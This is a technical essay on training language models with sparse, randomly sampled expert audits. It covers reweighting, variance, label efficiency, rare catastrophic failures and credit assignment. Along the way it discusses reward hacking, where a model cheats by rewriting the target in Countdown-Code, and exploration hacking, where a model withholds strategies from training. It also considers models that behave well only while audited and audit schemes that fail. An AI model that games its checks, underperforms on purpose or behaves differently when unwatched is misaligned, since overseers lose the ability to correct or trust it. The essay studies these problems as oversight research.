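Li and colleagues used a formula of this kind to train a 3-billion-parameter model in Countdown-Code, an environment where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in a file that also states the target, so it can cheat by changing the target to match its answer. The basic test gives 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a well-formed failure. A stricter program stands in for the expert, and the researchers wanted a cheating output to earn −0.8 on average. They audited 28% of passing outputs. If a caught cheat simply received −0.8, cheating would earn an average of $0.28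 \times (-0.8) + 0.72 \times 1.2 = 0.64$, more than three times the reward for an honest failure. Dividing the correction by the audit rate gives a caught cheat −5.94 instead, which brings the average down to −0.8.

When training began, about a quarter of the outputs were cheats. In a run with random audits and the undivided penalty, cheating rose to 50% by the last ten steps. In three runs with the divided penalty, it fell below 1%. The comparison is imperfect because there was only one undivided run, it audited all the outputs for a prompt together, and the divided runs also had group normalization turned off. But the difference is large and in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

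Li and colleagues also prove a general version of the equality. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, with no further normalization, an audit scheme affects the average gradient only through each cheat's expected penalty, which is the probability of auditing it times the amount the trainer then takes off its reward. Taking 7.14 off 28% of cheats therefore has the same average effect as taking 2 off all of them. Whether the trainer audits a prompt's outputs separately or all together changes the noise but not the average.

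### Reinforcement and deterrence

It is tempting to think of rare audits with large weights as a threat, like heavy fines for dodging fares on a train with few inspectors. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968. His offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the idea to a model that solves problems and another model that audits it. They define a deterrence margin,

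$$\text{audit probability} \times (\text{reward for good conduct} - \text{reward when caught}) - \text{gain from misconduct},$$

and good conduct pays when the margin is positive. If the audit probability is 5% and the gain from misconduct is 1, the difference between the two rewards has to exceed 20.

This is the same 20 as in the running example, since both calculations divide by the audit rate, but it affects behaviour differently. The fare dodger has to know roughly how often inspectors come and decide whether the risk is worth it, whereas a policy gradient doesn't require the model to anticipate audits. The shortcut becomes less common because experts audited some outputs and training then changed the parameters. The parameters would change just as much if the model had no information about audits. Announcing audits and never carrying them out may deter a fare dodger, but it contributes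 nothing to a policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes the behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that the model reasons about its rewards.

Deterrence and averaging also differ in how large the penalty should be. Deterrence needs a penalty of at least 20, and a larger one deters more, but averaging needs a weight of exactly 20. A trainer who used 40 for failures and 20 for successes would train the model on a goal in which failures matter twice as much as the expert said.

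A capable model might still reason about audits and behave well only because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. The average gradient is the same whatever the model's reasons, so we can't use it to tell whether the trained model's good behaviour depends on expecting audits.

Deterrence also gives an auditor that is rewarded for catching problems less reason to keep auditing. In the scheme that Agarwal and colleagues study, the auditor is a model that learns from its own rewards. Suppose it gains 1 for each problem it catches, loses 0.1 for each audit, and loses a further 0.5 for a false alarm, which means auditing good work. Auditing then lowers its reward on average once the other model behaves well more than 60% of the time. As the auditor stops auditing, misconduct becomes rewarding for the other model again, and the cycle can repeat. Agarwal and colleagues address this by repeatedly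 adjusting both models' rewards during training.

With random expert audits, the trainer sets the audit rate, and the experts are paid whether or not they find anything. The company paying them may still be tempted to stop the audits after months of finding nothing. If it does, and the cheap tests still reward the shortcut, training will start to bring the shortcut back.

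## How noisy the signal is and how many audits it takes

A signal can be right on average and still vary so much from batch to batch that a model learns slowly or not at all. At an audit rate of 5%, a good output counts as 20 if it is drawn for audit and as 0 if it is not, and each update uses only one draw.

### The variance of a weighted reward

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square of $(Z/p)R$ is $R^2/p^2$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so it averages $\mathbb{E}[R^2]/p$. Writing $\mu$ for the average reward,

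$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{Z}{p}R\Big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R^2]}{p} - \mu^2.$$

Rewards of 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so here $\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \mu$. In the running example, experts would pass 60% of honest outputs and 20% of shortcut outputs. The variance is therefore $0.6/0.05 - 0.36 = 11.64$ for the honest method and $0.2/0.05 - 0.04 = 3.96$ for the shortcut. Under a full audit, the variances would be 0.24 and 0.16.

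To see where the increase comes from, we can rewrite the formula as

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{Z}{p}R\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[R^2],$$

which for the honest method is $0.24 + 19 \times 0.6$. About 98% of the noise comes from the draw and only 2% from the difference between good and bad outputs. Li and colleagues derive the same factor, $(1-p)/p$, for a scheme that audits either all of a prompt's outputs or none of them. The factor is 2.6 at their audit rate of 28%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%.

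Suppose that the model produces 1,000 outputs with each method. The trainer wants to know how much better the honest method is, and the true gap is 0.4. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, depends on how the trainer uses the audits:

| | Honest method | Shortcut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, 5% audited | 0.108 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Plain average of the audited outputs | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
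| Full audit | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

The weighted estimate of the gap will usually fall between about 0.15 and 0.65. That is enough to show which method is better, but not by how much.

The standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.089 only because each method has 50 verdicts instead of 1,000. With a twentieth of the verdicts, the standard error is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as large.

The further increase to 0.125 comes from random variation in the number of audits, which carries no information about the outputs. If the trainer decides at random, separately for each output, whether to audit it, the number of audits typically varies by about seven either way. The weighted estimate multiplies the successes by 20 and divides by 1,000, which is the same as dividing by 50, however many audits there were. If 60 honest outputs are audited and 36 pass, the weighted estimate is $36/50 = 0.72$,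 whereas the plain average is $36/60 = 0.6$.

### Audits are the unit of cost

For an average over $N$ outputs, the trainer divides the variance by $N$. If $n = pN$ is the expected number of audits, this gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R^2]}{n} - \frac{\mu^2}{N}.$$

The number of outputs appears only in the second term, which is tiny when the audit rate is low. With 50 audits, the variance is 0.01164 for 1,000 honest outputs and 0.01200 for a million, so the estimate is slightly worse with more outputs.

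A company can't make up for scarce experts by generating more outputs. To halve the standard error, it needs four times as many audits. An audit rate of 0.1% gives 100,000 audits a month for a product with a hundred million monthly outputs, which may be ample, but only ten for a training run with 10,000 outputs, which may be far too few.

### Centring the reward first

The trainer can remove most of the noise in the number of audits by subtracting a baseline $b$ before dividing by the audit rate. The variance becomes

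$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{Z}{p}(R-b)\Big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]}{p} - (\mu-b)^2.$$

With $b = 0.6$, the honest method's variance falls from 11.64 to $0.24/0.05 = 4.8$. An audited success now counts as $20 \times 0.4 = 8$, an audited failure as $20 \times (-0.6) = -12$ and an unaudited output as 0. If chance produces ten extra audits, they will contain about six successes and four failures, whose values cancel. A baseline of 0.2 for the shortcut brings its variance to 3.2. The trainer adds each baseline back to recover the average reward, and the standard error of the gap is 0.089, the same as for the plain averages.

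The order of the two operations matters because subtracting the baseline after the division shifts every value by the same amount, which leaves the variance at 11.64.

In a policy gradient, though, the trainer can't use 0.6 for honest outputs and 0.2 for shortcuts, because a baseline must not depend on which output the policy produced. With those two baselines, both methods would have an average advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing. A single baseline of 0.4 for both gives variances of 5.56 and 3.96 and a standard error of 0.098, so it still provides most of the benefit. (A separate guess for each output is possible if the trainer adds the guess back whether or not an expert audits the output, which is how a cheap judge can reduce the noise further.)

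Centring doesn't reduce the noise from having few verdicts. Suppose two methods succeed 60% and 58% of the time, a difference that a company might well care about. For the gap of 0.02 to be twice its standard error, experts have to audit about 4,800 outputs of each method. At ten minutes per audit, those 9,600 audits take 1,600 hours.

### From rewards to the policy gradient

Since the training update multiplies each reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the squared length of this gradient enters the variance:

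$$V_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\|\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}{p} - \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

Here $V_1$ is the variance of one output's contribution, summed over all the parameters. Averaging over a batch of $N$ independent outputs divides this variance by $N$.

In the earlier batch, the model used the honest method for about 200 of 1,000 outputs, and the average push toward honesty was 0.064. With 50 audits and no baseline, the standard error of that push is 0.041, and roughly one batch in 17 pushes the model toward the shortcut. Subtracting a baseline of 0.28 before the weighting reduces the standard error to 0.031, and about one batch in 50 pushes the model toward the shortcut. Subtracting the same baseline after the weighting reduces the standard error only to 0.040.

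Honest outputs make up only a fifth of this batch but account for 89% of the noise. Each one moves the parameter by 0.8 per unit of advantage, compared with 0.2 for a shortcut output, and the variance depends on the square of that movement. The trainer can therefore reduce the noise by auditing honest outputs more often. Auditing 14.7% of them and 2.6% of the others, with weights adjusted to match, uses the same 50 audits and nearly halves the variance. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* derives a similar rule for estimating a cheap judge's errors and includes a case where a uniform audit rate is worse by a large factor.

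Longer outputs also make the signal noisier. The gradient has one term per token, and on average its squared length is the sum of the terms' squared lengths. If tokens contribute about equally, a verdict on a 10,000-token brief carries about ten times as much noise as a verdict on a 1,000-token letter.

Noise also depends on which of a prompt's answers get audited. For example, a prompt in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle that Li and colleagues used, might have eight answers, four of them cheats with a reward of 1.2 and four of them failures with a reward of 0.2. Before any audit, each cheat has an advantage of 0.5 over the group's average. If an audit catches one cheat and changes its reward to −5.94, the average drops and the advantage of the other three rises to 1.39. Training then discourages the caught cheat but encourages the other three more strongly than before, even though they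 may be almost identical to it. In tests on LeetCode programming problems, Li and colleagues found that this kind of luck was a large source of noise in a single update. Auditing all of a prompt's answers together avoids the problem, but the same number of audits then covers fewer prompts.

### From variance to training steps

Moya and colleagues' theory does not cover how much the noise slows training, because it models training as gradient flow, in which the parameters follow the exact average gradient. Real training takes discrete steps along noisy estimates of that gradient.

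Suppose that the gradient of the average reward can't change faster than a constant $L$ times the distance the parameters move. If the trainer takes a step with learning rate $\eta$ along an unbiased estimate with variance $V$, the average reward rises in expectation by at least

$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\|\nabla J\|^2 + V\big).$$

The gain grows in proportion to the learning rate and the damage from noise grows with its square, so noisier gradients call for smaller steps. At the best learning rate, the guaranteed gain is

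$$\frac{\|\nabla J\|^2}{2L} \times \frac{1}{1 + V/\|\nabla J\|^2}.$$

Without noise, the second factor would be 1. Noise therefore multiplies the number of steps by about $1 + V/\|\nabla J\|^2$. In the running example with the centred reward, this is very nearly $1 + 12/n$, where $n$ is the number of audits per step. Making as much guaranteed progress as 100 noise-free steps would then take:

| Audits per step | Steps | Total audits |
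|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 12 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 124 | 6,200 |
| 1,000 (full audit) | 101 | 101,000 |

Auditing every output would take 16 times as much expert time as auditing 5% of them and would save less than a fifth of the training steps. The best argument for sparse audits is that once a batch has enough verdicts to point the update in roughly the right direction, more verdicts add little.

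The number 12 is for a toy model with one parameter. In a network with billions of parameters, training on an audited output also changes many parameters unrelated to why it passed or failed, which adds noise. The corresponding number could be in the thousands or more, and it changes during training. Even in the toy model, it rises to about 200 when the model uses the honest method for 99% of outputs, because few audits then include a shortcut, and rare failures are even harder.

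Adding up the one-step bound over a run of $T$ steps gives a standard result for stochastic gradient descent, the general name for training on noisy gradients. If the run is long enough and the learning rate is well chosen, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2L\Delta V}{T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that the average reward could still improve. A gradient near zero means that training has little left to gain from small changes. To reach a given value of this bound, $T$ has to grow in proportion to $V$. Since $V$ is roughly a constant divided by the number of audits per step, the bound depends on $nT$, the total number of audits in the run. Cutting the audit rate from 100% to 5% with the same batch size then means about 20 times as many steps and no saving in audits. The savings in the table come from the other regime, in which a full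 audit gives each step more precision than it needs.

The trainer can compensate for a noisy signal with larger batches or a smaller learning rate. Larger batches contain more audits, which makes each step more accurate, but they take more expert time per step, and training pauses until the verdicts arrive. A smaller learning rate needs no extra audits per step but requires more steps, each with its own outputs to generate and audit.

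Averaging gradients over steps makes the parameters' path smoother, but it can't replace missing audits. Optimizers commonly keep a running average of recent gradients, in which the newest might have a weight of one tenth. If the noise is independent from step to step, that average has a nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient. But each gradient stays in the average for many steps and eventually moves the parameters by its full amount, so the total noise that reaches the model hardly changes. The average also includes gradients from slightly older versions of the policy, which are useful only if the policy is changing slowly.

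DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run produced 512 outputs at each of 10,400 steps, so auditing 1% of them would have meant about five audits per step and 53,000 in total. At ten minutes each and $50 an hour, the audits would have cost about $440,000, which is roughly twice the price of the computing but still affordable for a company. Whether 53,000 verdicts would have been enough would have to be tested. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest caution, since noise made their models less accurate even when the average update was right.

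### How few labels training can use

The best-known early evidence, from the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, looks very encouraging. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 of these choices nearly matched agents that always saw the true reward. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, took 900 choices and less than an hour of someone's time.

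Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human choices, the agents learned something on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it, even when a program gave perfectly consistent feedback. In Q*bert, the agent with human feedback failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

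These agents, though, learned from a reward model that was trained on the choices and scored everything they did, not from a weighted signal. This works with few labels if the reward is easy to learn. In the robotics tasks, the reward was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities, usually a linear one. A reward model for legal briefs has far more to learn, and wherever it is wrong, the policy can find errors that it accepts. The 700 choices are therefore weak evidence of how a model would fare with 700 audits and no reward model to score the unaudited outputs.

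Recent work on language models has a similar limitation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fewer than 20,000 human choices were enough to match a standard method that used 200,000. Both methods depend on a reward model. The new one updates the reward model and the policy as the choices arrive, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to ask about, so the questions are not a random sample. The tenfold saving was measured, but the paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold saving, with a million labels matching a billion under the standard method.

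With labels on a tenth of the training problems, *TraPO* (2025) reports results close to full supervision, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results better than full supervision. On the remaining problems, the model in effect grades itself. Zhu and colleagues use the labelled problems to learn how the model's internal features differ between right and wrong answers, and use that difference to decide which of its own grades to trust. They say that training without any labels tends to end in severe collapse, so a few true labels seem to help a lot in keeping the self-grading accurate. As with a reward model, the training signal is biased wherever the grades are wrong in a way that the labelled problems don't reveal.

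These figures are also easy to misread because a "label" in this research is the correct answer to a problem, which a program can use to grade any number of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports training on a single problem, and describes earlier work in which training on 1,400 selected problems worked as well as training on the full 8,500. But even with one problem, the model answers it many times and the program grades every answer. If an expert had to judge each answer separately, using fewer problems would no longer reduce the expert's work.

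In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of mathematics problems more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, while 100 led to overfitting. An expert who can write an answer key or a thorough set of tests might therefore need to write only one for every 25 problems that the run would otherwise use. An audit verdict is harder to reuse because it applies to one output. Once the policy has changed, the trainer can reuse the verdict only by correcting for how much more or less likely that output has become.

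### Whether larger models need fewer verdicts

If larger models learn more from each verdict, developers might do best with fewer and much more expensive audits than they use today. Christiano conjectures that a sophisticated learner would need few labels, which would also favor this approach.

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct test. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems with automatic grading, and measured the share of held-out problems that each model got wrong. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ problems, this error rate falls roughly as $D^{-k(N)}$, with

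$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

Larger models start with fewer errors and have a higher $k$, so the same number of problems reduces their errors by a larger proportion. But $k$ levels off as models grow. A model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum $k$, one three times as large has three-quarters of it, and one nine times as large has 90%. In the experiments, the gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula also fits Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

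This supports the claim within the range tested. If every model samples the same number of answers per problem, a larger model also needs fewer graded answers to reach a given error rate. But at ten minutes per answer, experts would need more than 8,000 hours to judge even one answer for each of 50,000 problems, and GRPO samples several answers per problem. The trained models improved on other mathematics tests but only marginally on programming, and the larger ones got worse at a set of logic puzzles.

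A model's size may matter less than how often it already does what the trainer wants, since an audit can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The original showed the target behaviour in 3.9% of its outputs, and the version with extra fine-tuning showed it in 26.6%. Both learned the behaviour with dense rewards, reaching match rates above 85%, but only the fine-tuned version learned it with sparse rewards.

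Sparse audits aren't the same as the sparse rewards in that experiment, but arithmetic suggests a similar difficulty. If a behaviour occurs in 26.6% of outputs, fifty random audits will include about 13 examples of it on average. If it occurs in 3.9%, they will include about two, and roughly one batch of fifty in seven will include none. A larger model doesn't always start with a higher rate. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B showed the target behaviour in 0.0% of its outputs before fine-tuning and 42.8% after it.

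*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. If the original model gives the right output with reasonable probability, the number of reward queries needed to learn it stays manageable. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from verdicts on finished outputs may need exponentially many queries to improve much on the original model. So a larger model is likely to need fewer audits for work it already gets right some of the time. When a model almost never gets the work right, a developer would do better to have the experts first write examples for it to imitate.

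## Rare and irreversible failures

So far we have assumed that a trainer cares about a model's average output. That is reasonable for a model that drafts letters, where one terrible letter in 100,000 hardly matters, but not for a model that could wipe a hospital's records, because good work afterwards can't make up for doing that even once.

### The low-stakes condition

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano defines a situation as *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. In such a situation, a few bad decisions can't do serious harm before we can correct the system, so we care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training doesn't meet this condition.

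In the formal version, let $\rho$ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, compared with the best alternative, if the system behaves well from then on. Let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before training can take a given one into account. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ in total compared with a system that always does what we want. The average loss per decision then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

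Suppose a model drafts 10,000 letters a day and auditing and retraining take a week, so $k$ is 70,000. If the worst possible letter costs $1 to fix, $\rho k$ is $70,000, which a company can absorb. If the same model can also delete a customer database worth $50 million, $\rho$ alone is $50 million. The stakes therefore depend on what the company lets the model do, and backups or spending limits can lower them without changing the model.

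Random audits suit the low-stakes case. Christiano argues that a trainer with a perfect objective could reach the goal by continually training on an unbiased estimate of each decision's value. If the experts are right, dividing audited rewards by the audit rate gives such an estimate. When conditions change, the model may do badly for a while, but audits of its new outputs will correct it, and the harm done in the meantime is small by assumption.

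The mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, in which gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano gives only heuristic reasons to expect a similar bound there. Sparse audits also loosen the bound, because it grows in proportion to the typical (root-mean-square) size of the gradient estimates. That size is about ten times larger when experts audit 1% of outputs than when they audit all of them.

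Low stakes don't make a system safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin that world gradually if people couldn't understand the steps.

Outside low-stakes settings, random audits are a problem because they happen after the fact. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, he calculates that at an audit rate of 1%, a system makes 99 unreviewed bad decisions on average before one receives negative feedback. This average is the same however rare the failure is. The total harm by the first correction is therefore about $100 if each failure costs a dollar, and about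 a hundred deaths if each failure kills someone.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Rare failures are hard to catch even when they are harmless enough to wait for. Take a model that fails badly in one output in 100,000, with experts auditing 1% of its outputs. A million outputs contain ten failures on average, and the audits catch an average of 0.1 of them. The chance of catching at least one is

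$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5} \times 0.01)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of auditing at least one failure, the company must produce about 30 million outputs ($\ln 20 / 10^{-7}$) and audit 300,000 of them. At ten minutes each, the audits take 50,000 hours, and the model will have failed about 300 times by the end.

Raising the audit rate to 10% cuts the outputs to 3 million and the failures to 30, but experts still must do 300,000 audits, because the number needed is about three divided by the failure rate, whatever the audit rate.

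A clean record is therefore weak evidence. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) gives the general rule that if an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$. If experts audit 10,000 of the million outputs and find nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

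Dividing by the audit rate doesn't solve this. If a full audit took 1 off the reward for each failure, the total penalty over a million outputs would average 10. With 1% audits, each failure that an expert catches counts as −100, and training runs of a million outputs divide up like this:

| Failures caught | Share of runs | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 |
| One | 9.0% | −100 |
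| Two or more | 0.5% | −200 or beyond |

The average is −10, the correct value, but nine in ten runs get no signal about the failure, and the rest get one that is at least ten times too strong.

Penalizing failures in proportion to their harm makes the signal even more erratic. If a failure is 100,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, its reward should be −100,000, which lowers the average reward by 1. Dividing by the audit rate turns this into −10 million. By the earlier variance formula, the standard deviation of a single weighted reward is then about 3,200, so experts need 100,000 audits to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. The size of the penalty makes no difference in runs where the audits catch no failure, and when they do catch one, a learning rate that suits every other update may be large enough to badly damage the model.

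Severe failures may resemble milder ones that are common enough for audits to catch. An agent that deletes a live database because it assumed the database was a test copy makes much the same mistake as one that deletes temporary files without checking whose they are. If the milder mistake happens in one output in 200, 10,000 audits will include about 50 examples, and training against them may make both mistakes less likely. This seems plausible for ordinary carelessness. But the same audits can't confirm that the training made database deletions rarer, because they would probably have found none even without it.

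Failures this rare occur in real models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automatic judge classified the answers, and if it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would flag 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result.

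### Behaviour that never comes up

An audit can only reinforce behaviour the model produces. This limit comes from the policy gradient itself, so auditing every output would not remove it.

In the earlier model with one right answer, one wrong answer and a single parameter, raising the probability of the right answer from 20% to 50% takes seven steps with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1. Starting from one in a million takes about a million steps, because the gradient is proportional to the probability of the right answer. If training uses sampled outputs instead of exact gradients, the model will usually not produce the right answer at all, so there is nothing to reinforce.

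Wu and colleagues looked for this limit in models trained with automatic verifiers. They sampled up to thousands of answers per question before and after training and counted the questions that each model solved at least once. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its original version never had, but failed to solve 175 that the original had solved. Chance would have produced about as many gains as losses. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the trained model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, against 12% for the original, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. Training had mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve some of the time.

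(A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so "never" here means too rarely for anyone to sample. Training can raise such a probability, and 48 new questions is more than none.)

The same limit applies to bad behaviour. A coding agent that never has access to live customer data during training can't mishandle it, so no audit penalizes the agent for doing so. Its handling of that data after release then depends on how it generalizes from other tasks. If audits continue after release, they will eventually sample the new behaviour, but only after it has started.

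A capable model might also keep some behaviour out of training on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, discuss *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Their argument that an AI research agent is safe needs evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards in this way. They have several ideas for getting this evidence but say they don't yet know how to make it robust.

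The researcher Daniel Ziegler says in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that even a perfect training signal wouldn't rule out the model Dai warns about, which behaves well only while the audits last.

### Eliciting failures on purpose

A trainer doesn't have to wait for a failure to occur in use, because experts can judge invented situations as well as real ones. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano describes an ideal procedure in which the trainer runs the model in every possible environment before it acts in the world, penalizes any catastrophe and starts again, until none remains. This search would be exponentially long, so he suggests instead training an adversary, a second model rewarded for constructing situations in which the first one fails. The adversary may miss failures that later occur in use, and Christiano doesn't think the method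 can work on its own.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tested the approach on a classifier that filters out text in which someone gets injured. The researchers had people look for injuries that the classifier missed, then trained it on those examples. Afterwards, people took 44 minutes to find a new failure instead of 20, or 26 minutes instead of 13 with a tool to help them. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. Doubling the search time is progress, but anyone willing to spend an hour could probably still find a failure.

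Angell and colleagues instead make harmful outputs more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They sample from this altered model and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weights correct for the altered sampling in the same way that dividing by the audit rate corrects for uneven auditing.

If the altered model fails in 10% of its outputs instead of one in 100,000, and every failure is 10,000 times as likely as before, then 100 audits find about ten failures. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated failure rate is

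$$\frac{10 \times 0.0001}{100} = 10^{-5},$$

which is correct. A reward of −100,000 now counts as −10 instead of −10 million, so a trainer could get a usable signal from a hundred audits. In practice the ratios vary from output to output, which adds noise. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and they used the method to measure failures, without training on the results. *FIRE* (2022) does use such weights in training. It teaches a system that manages network services to prepare for server failures by simulating them more often than they happen. That is an easier problem, since the designer of a simulation sets the failure rate directly.

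The altered model also has to produce every kind of failure that the original can. Angell and colleagues build their vector from examples of safe and unsafe text, so it favours harms that people have already thought of. An unfamiliar failure may be as rare in the altered model as in the original.

A company can sometimes forecast a failure that it hasn't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of 900 test prompts was to produce dangerous information, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest among 90,000 prompts. In their tests of misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. A forecast can give a company reason not to release a model, but the company still needs examples of the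 failure to train against.

### Auditing dangerous outputs more often

If severe failures mostly occur in a recognizable kind of output, the trainer can audit that kind at a higher known rate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million outputs delete data or move money, and that these 1,000 contain nine of the ten severe failures in the million. Experts can audit all 1,000, with a weight of 1, and a random 9,000 of the rest, with a weight of 111. They still do 10,000 audits, but on average they now catch about nine failures instead of 0.1, and the penalties for those nine need no multiplication.

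The tenth failure is now slightly less likely to come up for audit than it was under a uniform rate. The scheme also relies on the trainer knowing which cases are dangerous, and Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* gives an example in which the dangerous case is easy to miss. An AI must say whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even, and the trainer checks its answer by repeatedly splitting the range in half and following one half at random, down to a single number. If the AI is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answer for the whole range is always wrong, but the check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that the trainer needs some way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

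### Checking before an action takes effect

Even frequent audits come too late to prevent an irreversible failure. An expert can prevent one only by judging the action before the model takes it. In *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, Evans aims for zero catastrophes both during training and after release, with a human overseer who intervenes. He distinguishes a car that drives too slowly, which training can correct afterwards, from one that goes off the road and hits a pedestrian.

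In the example above, holding back the 1,000 dangerous outputs until an expert approves them takes about 170 hours of expert time per million outputs, compared with about 170,000 for holding back everything. If the experts are right, this prevents nine of the ten failures. The trainer should still penalize a blocked action as heavily as if it had gone ahead, or the model will learn that it can attempt such actions without penalty. Advance checks also work only when there is time for them, so they can't be used for a model driving a car in traffic.

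Buhl and colleagues combine advance checks with limits on what the system can do. Their research agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then submits a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Developers use the paper only if it passes several rounds of a debate in which AI systems argue over whether it contains false claims. If each round independently missed a serious flaw 20% of the time, five rounds would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But rounds run with the same models are likely to miss the same flaws, so the true figure would be higher. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that such checks may not catch errors that are harmful only in combination.

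## Tracing one verdict to the part of the work that earned it

An expert who audits a legal brief or a day's work by a coding agent returns a single number. The work may run to tens of thousands of tokens, most of which didn't affect whether it passed. Researchers call the problem of working out which parts led to the reward *credit assignment*.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on tracing a verdict to the part of the work responsible for it. A model solves an easy mathematics problem in about 500 tokens and may use more than 30,000 on a hard one. An agent that browses the web or writes software works in turns, each made up of a call to the model and a response from the environment. Its runs last from ten to more than 100 turns and often reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. These long runs are also among the hardest outputs to check automatically, so a trainer would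 most want an expert to check them.

### The same push for every token

With audit rate $p$, baseline $b$ and one gradient term for each of its $T$ tokens, an output contributes

$$\frac{Z}{p}(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

to the update. The factor in front is the same for every token, and *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the same arrangement for whole agent runs. If a wrong command at turn 3 ruins a run, Zhang points out, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

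The training updates are still right on average. An action that makes no difference to the result appears in both successful and failed runs, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out. But they cancel only over many runs, and here each run takes an expert's time.

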